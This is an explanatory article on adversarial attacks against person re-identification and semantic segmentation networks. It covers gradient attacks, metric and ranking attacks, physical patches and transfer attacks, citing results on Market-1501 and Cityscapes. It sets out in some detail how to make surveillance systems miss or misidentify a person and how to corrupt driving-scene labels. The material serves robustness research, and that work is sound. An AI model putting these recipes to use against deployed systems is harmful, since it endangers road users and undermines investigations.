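# Adversarial attacks on person re-identification and semantic segmentation

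## What do the two tasks compute, and what counts as an attack on them?

Person re-identification and semantic segmentation are computer vision tasks. Person re-identification, or re-ID, takes an image of a person and searches for the same person in images from other cameras, usually using the whole body rather than the face. Its main use is video surveillance. Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel of an image, and one of its best-known applications is automated driving.

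Neural networks now perform both tasks. Someone who understands the network can make its output badly wrong by altering an image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Most research on these adversarial attacks concerns classifiers, which give one label to each image. But a deployed re-ID system no longer has classes, and a segmentation model makes hundreds of thousands of linked decisions about a single image.

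We can illustrate what each task computes with one frame from a camera above a street crossing, in which a woman in a red coat is halfway across.

### From the street camera to a ranked gallery

A re-ID network processes only part of the frame. A person detector draws a box around the woman, and the system cuts the box out and resizes it, often to 128 × 64 pixels. *Deep Learning for Person Re-identification* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2020) divides building such a system into five steps: collecting footage, cutting out the boxes, annotating which boxes from different cameras show the same person, training the network, and retrieval.

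Training looks like ordinary classification. Each person in the training set is a class, and the last layer of the network outputs one raw score, or logit, per person. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ the person it really shows, and $n$ the number of images in the batch. An image costs nothing if the network gives the right person probability 1, and the cost grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

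Almost none of the people a re-identification system has to find were in its training set. A classifier over the training identities can't recognize them, so engineers discard it and keep the layers below. Those layers output an embedding, a vector of numbers that describes the image. Engineers hope that two pictures of the same person will have nearby embeddings even if the network never trained on that person. *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2019) scales each embedding to length one and compares a query $q$ with a gallery image $g$ by the squared Euclidean distance $d(q,g) = \lVert f(q) - f(g)\rVert_2^2$, where $f$ is the network without its classifier.

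Since distance is what matters in use, one can also train on it directly. The triplet loss takes an anchor image $a$, a positive $p$ (same person) and a negative $n$ (someone else):

$$\mathcal{L}_{tri} = \max\bigl(\rho + d(a,p) - d(a,n),\; 0\bigr).$$

The triplet loss is zero once the positive is closer to the anchor than the negative by at least the margin $\rho$. Most triplets soon meet this condition and stop contributing to training, so training schemes select hard ones, such as the farthest positive and the nearest negative in a batch. Many re-ID models combine the triplet and cross-entropy losses.

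The operator then submits the woman's picture as the query. The system computes its distance to every image in the gallery and ranks the images from nearest to farthest.

Suppose the gallery holds five images, two of them show her, and the system ranks those two first and fourth. Rank-1 is 1 for this query because the top image is correct. Average precision takes the share of correct images so far at each correct image, which is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, and averages these to get 0.75. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all queries. If an attacker pushes her two images down to fourth and fifth place, rank-1 drops to 0 and average precision to (1/4 + 2/5)/2, or about 0.33. *Scalable Person Re-identification* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2015) defines average precision as the area under the precision-recall curve. Joining the points of that curve with straight lines gives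 0.71 for the original ranking instead of 0.75, so small differences between papers can come from the evaluation code.

### A class for every pixel

A segmentation model processes the whole frame. In the notation of Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, it outputs $K$ logits $u_{ij1}, \dots, u_{ijK}$ for the pixel at position $(i,j)$, one per class, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit:

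$$m_{ij} = \arg\max_{k} u_{ijk}.$$

The grid of all $m_{ij}$ is the class map. Training commonly applies the same cross-entropy as before at every pixel. Unlike in re-ID, the classifier is kept after training, because the classes are the same in training and in use. In the output, the woman in the red coat is a patch of "person" pixels, indistinguishable from any other pedestrian.

Images in Cityscapes, a standard driving dataset, measure 2048 × 1024 pixels, with 19 classes (*Adaptive Context Network for Scene Parsing*, 2019), so a segmentation network makes about 2.1 million decisions and produces about 40 million logits per frame. These decisions are interdependent because the network uses a wide area of the image to label each pixel, so a change in one place can alter labels in another.

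There are two usual scores. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label. Intersection over union, IoU, works class by class:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the pixels of the class that the model found, $FP$ the pixels it wrongly assigned to the class, and $FN$ the pixels it missed. Averaging over classes gives mIoU. Take a tiny image of 100 pixels, 96 of road and 4 of person, and a model that labels everything road. Pixel accuracy is 96%. The IoU for road is 96/100 and for person 0/4, so mIoU is 0.48. The pedestrian has vanished and only the second score registers it as a disaster.

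Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) warn in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* that even mIoU favours objects covering a large area, because evaluators count pixels over the whole test set, not image by image. A pedestrian close to the car contributes far more pixels than one fifty metres away. Cordts and colleagues proposed an additional score that adjusts each pixel's weight for the size of the object it belongs to.

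### The datasets

Most attack experiments use a few public datasets. The usual choice for re-ID is Market-1501. Zheng and colleagues set up six cameras in front of a campus supermarket and collected 32,668 boxes showing 1,501 people. An automatic detector cropped the images, so some bodies are cut off or off-centre. The training set has 750 people and the test set has the other 751, with 3,368 queries. Only images from other cameras count as correct matches, and each query has 14.8 of them on average. DukeMTMC-reID has 36,411 images from eight cameras at Duke University. According to *Advancements and Challenges in Deep Learning-Based Person Re-Identification* (2025), a review, it has 702 people for training and another 702 for testing, plus 408 distractors.

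Market-1501 is close to solved on unaltered images. The best method in the survey by Ye and colleagues reached 96.2% rank-1, against 93.5% for humans. On the larger MSMT17, with 15 cameras and 4,101 people, the best result was 82.3%. In these tests, the query person is always in the gallery. That is often not guaranteed in a real search, so the system must also detect when even the nearest match is too far away.

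Cityscapes was built for urban driving. Cordts and colleagues drove a camera car through 50 cities, mostly German, and published 5,000 images with fine pixel labels (2,975 for training, 500 for validation, 1,525 for testing) and 20,000 with coarse ones. Fine labels took more than an hour and a half per image. PASCAL VOC covers everyday objects. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, describes it as a dataset and an annual competition with five challenges, including segmentation. The 2012 edition has 20 object classes, and Dataset Ninja, an online catalogue, lists 1,464 training, 1,449 validation and 1,456 test images for segmentation.

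ADE20K has the widest range of scenes, from living rooms to streets. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes 20,210 training, 2,000 validation and 3,000 test images, and a benchmark of 150 classes. ADE20K is also the hardest to label consistently. When its single expert annotator relabelled 61 images six months later, only 82.4% of the pixels got the same label, whereas two Cityscapes annotators agreed on 96%. A pixel accuracy of 75% therefore means something different on the two datasets, even without an attack.

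### Adversarial examples, budgets and gradients

The basic definitions come from classification. An adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$, where $x$ is a correctly classified image and $\delta$ is a small perturbation chosen to make the model misclassify the input. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

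For example, a re-ID crop of 128 × 64 pixels has 24,576 colour values. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, which looks like faint noise at most. Changing every value by the full 8 levels gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1,254 levels. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of that size could instead turn eight pixels from black to white. A result under one kind of budget is therefore weak evidence about the other.

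Why should eight levels be enough to do any damage? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a linear model. If it has $n$ weights of average size $m$, shifting every input value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$. No single value has changed by more than $\varepsilon$, but the total grows with the number of values, and images have a great many. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. From this they derived the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

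$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\bigr).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's weights and $y$ the true label. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value increases the loss, and the attack moves every value to its limit in that direction. One step made a network misclassify 89.4% of its test images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, though the limit was large, at a quarter of the brightness range.

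A single large step trusts the gradient at the starting point too far. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\bigl(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ the projection back into it. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection is simply clipping. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. To aim at a chosen wrong label, the attacker puts that label in place of $y$ and steps down the loss instead of up.

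Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their evidence came from classifiers on two datasets of small images, and it doesn't show which loss an attacker should maximize. For segmentation, plain cross-entropy is a poor choice. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

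Both formulas use the gradient, which an attacker needs the model's weights to compute. An attacker with access to the weights is called a white-box attacker. Without them, an attacker can build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target, which is called a transfer attack. This can work because models with different architectures and training data often misclassify the same adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues still treat transfer attacks as the weaker threat, and the models they trained resisted them better than white-box attacks.

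An attacker may not know the image in advance either. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single $\delta$ that works on most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current $\delta$ fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest change that moves the image across a decision boundary, then projects the sum back into the budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 levels, a single perturbation per network changed the labels of 78% to 94% of unseen images, depending on the network. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 also changed the labels of more than half of the images on each of the five other networks tested.

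### Attacks that survive a camera

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can edit the digital image, but someone walking past a street camera can only change what is in front of the lens. Distance, angle, lighting and sensor noise then alter any pattern they put there before it reaches the network. Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working under much milder changes than these.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by putting the changes inside the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation, maximises

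$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\bigl[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\bigr],$$

where $t$ is a random transformation from a chosen distribution $T$ (a rotation, say, or a change of lighting), $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the price of visible change. Each step samples new simulated views, averages the gradients over them and updates the pattern once. The result should work from most views instead of perfectly from one. They 3D-printed a turtle with a texture optimised in this way to pass for a rifle, and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier called it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. A baseball made to pass for an espresso managed 59. Robustness has a price, since a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation.

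An adversarial patch is allowed to be visible. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced one region of the image with an optimised pattern and left the rest unchanged. They chose the patch $p$ to maximise the expected log-probability of the target class over random images, positions and transformations, so an attacker can print it without knowing the scene. The classifier labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but when a printed sticker was placed beside the fruit, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. They thought this worked because a classifier must pick the single most salient item in an image. They therefore expected a segmentation model to label a toaster patch as a toaster and the rest of the image to be unaffected, but they did not test this.

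FGSM and PGD need some adaptation for the two tasks. Their loss uses a true label $y$, which a re-ID system in use doesn't have, so the attacker has to target the distances between embeddings (a metric attack). The aim is either evasion, where the woman in the red coat no longer matches her own pictures, or impersonation, where she matches another person the attacker has chosen. Segmentation does have labels, but there is one for every pixel, and according to Croce and colleagues an attack must flip the predictions for 100,000 or more pixels with a single perturbation.

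| | Image classifier | Person re-identification | Semantic segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per image | One label | No label; one embedding, compared with every gallery image | One label per pixel, about 2.1 million in a Cityscapes frame |
| Test classes seen in training? | Yes | No, the people are new | Yes |
| What success means for the attacker | A wrong label, or a chosen one | True matches fall in the ranking, or a chosen person's images rise | As many wrong pixels as possible, or a chosen false map |
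| What the attacker can change | The image within a budget, or an object in view | The query or gallery images within a budget, or what a person wears | The whole frame within a budget, or a patch somewhere in the scene |

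## How do you attack a model that has no classes at test time?

The simplest approach is to use the classifier that was discarded after training, which an attacker with the full set of trained weights still has. They can run the woman's picture through it, treat the most probable training identity as the true label, and attack that label with FGSM or PGD. *Open Set Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) tested this as a baseline, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) still attacks re-ID queries through predicted labels. Attacking the predicted label does real damage, but far less than attacking the distances with the same perturbation budget.

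### Why a new label can leave the distances intact

In a simple example, embeddings are points on a unit circle, with the query at 40°, a second picture of the same woman at 44°, and a picture of a stranger at 90°. The boundary between two training identities is at 45°. A classification attack that moves the second picture to 47° changes its label, but its squared distance from the query only rises from 0.005 to 0.015. The stranger's squared distance is 0.71, so the second picture still ranks first. Bai and colleagues illustrate the same failure with two images that both cross a boundary and stay close together.

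Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for the weakness. First, the woman was never in the training set, so the predicted identity is only a training person who resembles her. Lowering that person's logit moves her embedding in the direction opposite that person's weight vector, which does not necessarily take it out of her own cluster. Second, the attack targets the logits, so it changes the embedding only as a side effect.

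In their ResNet-50, a common image network, the embedding has 2,048 numbers and the classifier has about 750 weight vectors, so the embedding can move in roughly 1,300 independent directions without changing any logit. Movement in those directions counts fully towards the distance between embeddings but doesn't help a classification attack.

Classification attacks can still work on re-ID, because the logits can't change unless the embedding does. Zheng and colleagues tested a baseline that pushes the image towards the least likely training identity. With a budget of 16/255, it cut rank-1 accuracy on Market-1501 from 88.6% to 4.9%. *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (2024) therefore goes too far in calling classification attacks inapplicable to tasks like re-ID.

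### Attacking the distance itself

Bai and colleagues replaced the classification loss with the distance that the system uses for ranking. Their metric attack on a gallery image $x$, given a query $q$, goes as follows:

1. Train the re-ID network as usual, freeze its weights and remove the classifier.
2. Choose a distance $d$, normally the squared Euclidean distance between embeddings.
3. Compute the gradient of $d(q,x)$ with respect to every colour value of $x$.
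4. Take a small step up the gradient to evade, or down it to impersonate.
5. Clip the result back into the budget and repeat from step 3.

This is PGD without the random start and with the distance as the loss:

$$x_{n+1} = \Psi_x^{\varepsilon}\bigl(x_n \pm \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{x_n} d(q, x_n))\bigr),$$

where $\Psi_x^{\varepsilon}$ does the clipping. For evasion (plus), $q$ and $x$ show the same person, and for impersonation (minus) they show different people. In the main tests, the budget was 5/255 and each step changed a colour value by one brightness level, for about six steps.

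In one of their examples, with a query and two gallery images, the attack lowered the query's similarity to the true match from 0.829 to 0.105 and raised its similarity to a false match from 0.120 to 0.803. If we read these numbers as cosines between embeddings of length one, a similarity of $s$ gives a squared distance of $2 - 2s$. The squared distance from the query to the true match then rises from 0.34 to 1.79, and the squared distance to the false match falls from 1.76 to 0.39. The corresponding angles rise from 34° to 84° for the true match and fall from 83° to 37° for the false one.

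Altering only the false match would have failed here, because its distance of 0.39 is still greater than the true match's 0.34. The attack would have barely worked if it had altered only the true match, moving it to 1.79 against the false match's 1.76. In a real gallery with thousands of strangers, many will be closer than 1.76, so evasion succeeds by a wider margin. Impersonation is harder because the altered image must be closer than the real matches.

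On Market-1501, Bai and colleagues used a metric attack on the gallery images that showed the person in each query. For a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy, mAP fell from 77.5 to 0.37, while a classification attack with the same iterative method only lowered it to 52.9. The metric attack raised the mean distance between queries and their true matches from 0.80 to 1.42. On DukeMTMC-reID, it lowered mAP from 67.7 to 0.18. They also show impersonation examples in which a search for a woman returned pictures of men near the top of the ranked list.

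### Other models, several models, another distance

The same attack worked on every network whose weights Bai and colleagues used. Besides the first ResNet-50, they attacked a ResNeXt-50, a DenseNet-121 and a second ResNet-50 trained with the triplet loss, and mAP on Market-1501 fell to between 0.2 and 0.5 each time. Training directly on distances, as the triplet loss does, therefore did not protect the model. The triplet model had the lowest mAP of the four under attack, though it was also the weakest on clean images.

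They then tested the images computed for the first ResNet-50 on other networks, including HACNN and Mancs, two leading re-ID models of the time. The table gives mAP on Market-1501 at 5/255, with the clean score in brackets.

| Method, using the first ResNet-50 | Same network (77.5) | ResNeXt-50 (78.2) | DenseNet-121 (79.1) | ResNet-50, triplet loss (67.9) | HACNN (75.3) | Mancs (82.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
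| One step (FGSM) | 7.1 | 33.7 | 36.4 | 30.5 | 44.0 | 43.5 |
| Many small steps | 0.4 | 25.1 | 29.4 | 24.1 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| Many small steps with momentum | 0.8 | 22.2 | 25.5 | 21.4 | 38.0 | 30.9 |

With momentum, each step of the attack also follows the average direction of earlier steps. This made the attack slightly weaker on the network it was computed for and stronger on all the others, perhaps because the attack without momentum fits one network too closely.

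HACNN held up better under these attacks than Mancs, although Mancs was better on clean images, so a higher benchmark score doesn't imply more robustness. Bai and colleagues suspect that the attention modules in both models help, but they haven't established the cause. The table contains no attack computed with either model's own weights, so it shows only that other networks' perturbations transfer to them less well, not that they are robust.

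An attacker can also target several networks at once. Bai and colleagues averaged the distances from three of their four base networks and perturbed images to increase that average. Against the first ResNet-50, which they had left out, the momentum version reduced mAP to 14.9, compared with 22.3 for the best attack from any other single network. HACNN's lowest mAP fell from 38.0 to 30.5. The ensemble attack was somewhat weaker on the networks it was built for, where mAP stayed at about 4 instead of dropping below 1. Later researchers designed attacks specifically to transfer.

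What if the attacker guesses the wrong distance? The Mahalanobis distance

$$d(q,x) = (f(q) - f(x))^{\mathsf T} M\, (f(q) - f(x))$$

uses a matrix $M$ to give some directions of the embedding more weight than others. Bai and colleagues used a method called XQDA to learn $M$ from data. When they attacked the Euclidean distance and ranked with XQDA, or did the reverse, accuracy was higher than when the two distances matched. A perturbation computed for one distance spends part of its effort in directions that the other distance counts less. But accuracy still fell quickly as the budget grew, so keeping the distance secret would be a poor defence. XQDA also cost a little accuracy on clean images, with an mAP of 75.9 instead of 77.5.

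### Attacks that need no second picture

For evasion, the attack above needs another picture of the same person to move away from. *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks* (Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch, 2020) calls such a reference image a guide. The attack moves away from a pushing guide, which shows the same person, and towards a pulling guide, which shows someone else.

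One pushing guide can be enough because of the triangle inequality. Write $\hat{x}$ for the attacked image, $g$ for the guide, $x_j$ for any other picture of the person and $D$ for the distance between their embeddings. Then

$$D(\hat{x}, x_j) \ge D(\hat{x}, g) - D(g, x_j).$$

If the attacked image is at a distance of 1.3 from the guide, and another picture of the same person is 0.5 from the guide, then the attacked image is at least 0.8 from that picture too. So the attacker doesn't need to know which pictures are in the gallery, as long as the person's pictures lie close together.

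The self-metric attack uses the image as its own guide, by moving it away from its original embedding. There is one technical problem. At the unaltered image this distance is zero, its minimum, and the gradient gives no direction in which to leave. Bouniot and colleagues therefore add random noise $\eta$ within the budget before the first step:

$$x^{(0)} = x + \eta, \qquad x^{(n+1)} = \Psi_x^{\varepsilon}\bigl(x^{(n)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{x^{(n)}} D(x^{(n)}, x))\bigr).$$

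Someone with the weights and a single picture of the woman can run this without knowing who she is.

With many labelled pictures, an attacker can use the furthest-negative attack. It averages the embeddings of each identity and picks the identity whose average is farthest from the attacked image. Each step moves the image's embedding away from all available pictures of the person in it and towards all those of the chosen identity. Bouniot and colleagues also tested pushing away and pulling towards separately. Pulling towards the farthest identity worked better than pushing away once the budget reached about 5/255, while pulling towards a random identity was always worse. Combining pushing with pulling towards the farthest identity was the strongest attack at every budget.

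Zheng and colleagues had earlier proposed the opposite-direction feature attack, which aims at the negative of the image's own embedding. It minimises

$$J(x') = \left\lVert \frac{f(x')}{\lVert f(x')\rVert} + \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert} \right\rVert^2.$$

If $J$ reaches zero, the similarity of a true match changes from $s$ to $-s$. The match at 0.829 above would then have a squared distance of 3.66, out of a maximum of 4.

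At 2/255, the opposite-direction attack was no better than the classification baselines on Market-1501, and all of them left rank-1 above 80%. At 8/255 it left a rank-1 of 11.0%, against 28.1% for the best baseline. At 16/255 it left a correct match among the first ten results for only 2.9% of queries, against 14.3% for the best baseline. Classification attacks did better at small budgets on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ten-class dataset where the measure is classification accuracy, the quantity they target. At 2/255, one of them left 15.5% accuracy, against 57.0% for the opposite-direction attack.

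One re-ID model, which compares people part by part, resisted better. Its rank-1 accuracy fell from 92.7% to 34.0% at a perturbation size of 16/255, where the first model's had dropped below 1%. *U-Turn* (Zheng, Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the work, found that the opposite-direction attack was consistently more successful than classification attacks on five retrieval datasets.

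Bouniot and colleagues compared the attacks, all of them white-box, by altering queries from Market-1501. The target was a ResNet-50 trained as a classifier, and the perturbation budget was 5/255.

| Attack | Pictures needed besides the attacked one | mAP, Euclidean distance | mAP, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.0 | 77.5 |
| Opposite-direction | None | 43.7 | 75.7 |
| Bai and colleagues' metric attack (evasion) | One of the same person | 3.2 | 0.21 |
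| Self-metric | None | 2.3 | 0.26 |
| Furthest-negative | Several of the same person, and labelled pictures of many others | 0.5 | 0.07 |

Extra pictures help the attacker but are hardly necessary. They also add little time. The furthest-negative attack took 310 seconds for all 3,368 queries on one graphics card, compared with 250 seconds for the self-metric attack.

The poor result for the opposite-direction attack is strange. For embeddings of length one, $J$ equals 4 minus the squared distance to the original embedding, so minimising $J$ maximises that distance, just as the self-metric attack does, apart from the noisy start. Zheng and colleagues also ranked by cosine and reduced mAP from 70.3 to 38.2 with a smaller budget of 4/255. The implementations probably differ. If Bouniot and colleagues ran the attack on embeddings not scaled to length one, its first steps would mostly shorten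 the vector instead of turning it. Shortening the vector changes Euclidean distances but not cosines, which matches the pattern in the table.

Results differ on whether the self-metric attack is as strong as the metric attack with a second picture. Gong, Huang and Chen (2021), in *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence*, used the same budget and number of steps as Bouniot and colleagues. In their test, the self-metric attack reduced mAP from 72.1 to 11.1, and the attack by Bai and colleagues reduced it to 4.3. They also proposed another attack that needs no second picture, which reduced mAP to 9.6. At every step, it greys out a random rectangle in a copy of the original and moves away from that copy.

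*Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite order at 8/255. The mAP of an undefended ResNet-50 falls from 78.5 on clean images to 0.27 under the self-metric attack, 1.25 under the attack that uses a second picture, and 0.20 under the furthest-negative attack. The order evidently depends on the set-up, but the undefended network does badly in all of these tests.

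### Altering the query or the gallery

These attacks work on either the query or a gallery image because the distance between two images is the same in both directions, but the practical consequences of the two choices are quite different. Bai et al. altered the gallery, while Zheng et al. and Bouniot et al. altered the query.

Altering the query spoils the search over the entire gallery, while altering a gallery image hides only one sighting. In the five-image gallery from before, the system ranked the woman's two pictures first and fourth. If the attacker alters only the first and it drops to last place, the other rises to third. Rank-1 is now zero, but an operator who looks at the whole first row still finds her. To hide her completely, the attacker would have to alter every picture of her, which on Market-1501 means about 15 per query. Zheng and colleagues chose to attack queries partly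 because a database can contain millions of images, and an attacker who alters the query needs no knowledge of them. For impersonation, altering a single gallery image may be enough, because one convincing false match at the top can mislead an investigation.

In surveillance, the person who submits the query normally wants a correct answer. To alter the query, an attacker would have to supply the photograph, for example by handing investigators a doctored picture, or break into the software between the upload and the network. Altering the gallery requires access to the stored images or the camera stream. If the system stores embeddings and does not process the images again, the attacker must alter the images before the embeddings are computed. An intruder with that much access could often just delete the pictures, but a perturbation leaves no gap for anyone to notice. Bai and colleagues mention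 criminals who hide themselves in a database, but also a benign use, protecting people with sensitive identities from tracking.

Online image search gives outsiders much easier access. In *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) describe a gallery attack in which a seller alters a product photo before uploading it, and a query attack in which an advertising company intercepts customers' search images and alters them to promote certain products.

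The attacker is sometimes the user. In *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) wanted to let people search for a private photo without showing it to the search company. They altered a harmless picture, such as a flower, until its embedding matched that of the private photo. The ranking uses only the query's embedding, so the altered flower retrieves the same results as the private photo would, or very similar ones. In re-ID terms, this is impersonation through the query. Their loss penalizes visible change rather than setting a fixed limit on it.

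Image resizing was also a practical obstacle. Retrieval systems resize images, and even different implementations of the same resizing method produced different embeddings, because much of the perturbation is fine detail that resizing changes. Blurring the image during the optimisation made the attack less sensitive to these differences. An attacker who alters a full photograph to fool a re-ID system would face a similar problem, since the system resizes its crops too.

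### Attacking the order of the list

A metric attack changes a distance and relies on the ranking to follow. An attacker may care about the ranking itself, for example to put one image ahead of all others. But a rank is a whole number, and a tiny change to the image usually leaves it exactly as it was, so it has no useful gradient. Zhou and colleagues got around this by writing the desired order as a set of inequalities. Candidate $c$ comes first for query $q$ if $d(q,c) < d(q,x)$ for every other gallery image $x$. To raise it for a set of queries $Q$, the attacker minimises

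$$L(c) = \sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{x \in X} \max\bigl(d(q,c) - d(q,x),\, 0\bigr),$$

where $X$ is the gallery. This is the triplet loss without a margin, turned against the model. A competitor that is already farther away than $c$ adds nothing to the sum, so the attack works only on those still ahead. The price is that the attacker must know the competitors' embeddings, which a metric attack doesn't require.

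They tested this on Stanford Online Products, a dataset of 120,000 eBay product photos, changing each pixel by at most about 2.5 brightness levels. A random candidate starts halfway down the list on average. The attack moved it practically to the top for one chosen query, and into the top 2.6% on average for ten queries at once. The reverse attack moved candidates from the top 2% almost to the end.

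Their query attacks had less effect, lifting one chosen candidate from the middle of the ranking to the top 4.8% and ten candidates to the top 26%, because they added a term that keeps the best original results near the top. Altering a query reorders the entire list, and a customer would notice if the results no longer matched the search. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a query attack moved a candidate to the top 6.3% with that term and to the top 0.2% without it. A re-ID attacker who wants the operator to trust the results would face the same trade-off.

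A gallery attacker must also decide which queries to prepare for. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, found that a rough idea of the queries is enough. They averaged the embeddings of 100 sample queries and used PGD, with a budget of 16/255, to move one image's embedding towards that average. In a test gallery of 5,000 photos, the altered image came first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 caption queries, whereas the unaltered photo that came first most often did so for 102. The attacker needed the model's weights but no knowledge of the other photos in the gallery.

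A person crop with this property would be a false match in many searches. It might be harder to make, though, because re-ID training teaches the model to place images of different people far apart. Zhang and colleagues did not test person images.

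## Do attacks on re-identification carry over to systems the attacker has never seen?

Attacks on re-identification do carry over to unseen systems, but they are much weaker there. Most attacks in the previous section used the target network's own weights, which a surveillance operator has no reason to share. An attacker without those weights has to work from a surrogate, a re-ID model they do have. With a budget of 8/255, the strongest transfer attack discussed below cuts the average mAP of eight unfamiliar networks from 76.7 to 21.2. White-box attacks often cut mAP to below 1 with a smaller budget.

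### Three gaps between the surrogate and the target

*Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* distinguishes three gaps that a transfer attack may have to cross:

- **Architecture.** The target is a different kind of network from the surrogate.
- **Dataset.** The images under attack come from cameras and places that the attacker had no pictures of when preparing the attack.
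- **Test domain.** The target itself is working away from home, because its training images came from somewhere other than the images it now has to match.

Bai and colleagues tested transfer across only the first gap, including with their ensemble attack. A real attacker could easily face all three. Suppose a company trains a network on footage from one city and installs it at the street crossing in another. An attacker who wants to hide the woman in the red coat then has neither the network nor footage from either city.

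Attacks on classifiers usually have to transfer only between architectures, because researchers tend to assume that the attacker has the target's training data. The surrogate and target then have the same classes, so both must learn to separate cats from dogs, for example. Re-ID is an open-set problem, with new people at test time, so two models may have no training identities in common, and each can arrange its embedding space differently. To transfer, an attack has to disturb features that both models use to tell unfamiliar people apart.

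The test-domain gap also lowers re-ID accuracy when there is no attack. Eight networks trained on DukeMTMC-reID reach a mean mAP of 65.0 on that dataset's test images, but the same architectures trained on Market-1501 reach only 21.6 on those images. An attack can remove less accuracy when the training and test datasets differ, so the score before the attack matters as much as the score after it.

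### A generator that reverses the ranking

PGD solves a new optimisation problem for every image and tends to fit the surrogate too closely. In *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead trained a second network to produce the perturbations. This generator outputs noise for a person image in a single pass, so what it learns has to work on many people.

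During training, the generator adds noise to a batch of labelled images and a frozen re-ID model computes their embeddings. The main loss is a triplet loss with the roles reversed. In the notation used earlier,

$$\mathcal{L}_{mis} = \sum_{\hat{x}} \max\bigl(\max_{n} d(\hat{x}, n) - \min_{p} d(\hat{x}, p) + \Delta,\; 0\bigr),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is an altered image, $p$ runs over the other pictures of the same person in the batch, $n$ over pictures of other people, and $\Delta$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero only when the farthest stranger is closer to $\hat{x}$ than the nearest picture of the right person.

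The objective has three more terms. The identity term pushes the image towards unlikely training identities, and another term penalises visible change. The third comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell altered images from real ones while the generator learns to fool it. The mis-ranking loss contributes most to the attack's effect. Against AlignedReID, a model that compares people part by part, it cut rank-1 accuracy from 91.8% to 4.5% on its own. The identity term alone cut it to 13.7%, and the two together cut it to 1.4%.

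Those are white-box results at 16/255. In the hardest transfer test, Wang and colleagues prepared the attack on AlignedReID and Market-1501 and used it on LSRO, a DenseNet-based model, on DukeMTMC-reID. Rank-1 fell from 72.0% to 19.4% and mAP from 55.2 to 15.2. Their figures don't support their claim that attacks across datasets were almost as good as white-box attacks. With the architecture unchanged, rank-1 after the attack was between 4.9% and 35.1% on other datasets, compared with 1.4% in the white-box test.

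The budget matters a great deal too. Reducing it from 16/255 to 10/255 raised the white-box rank-1 from 1.4% to 24.4%.

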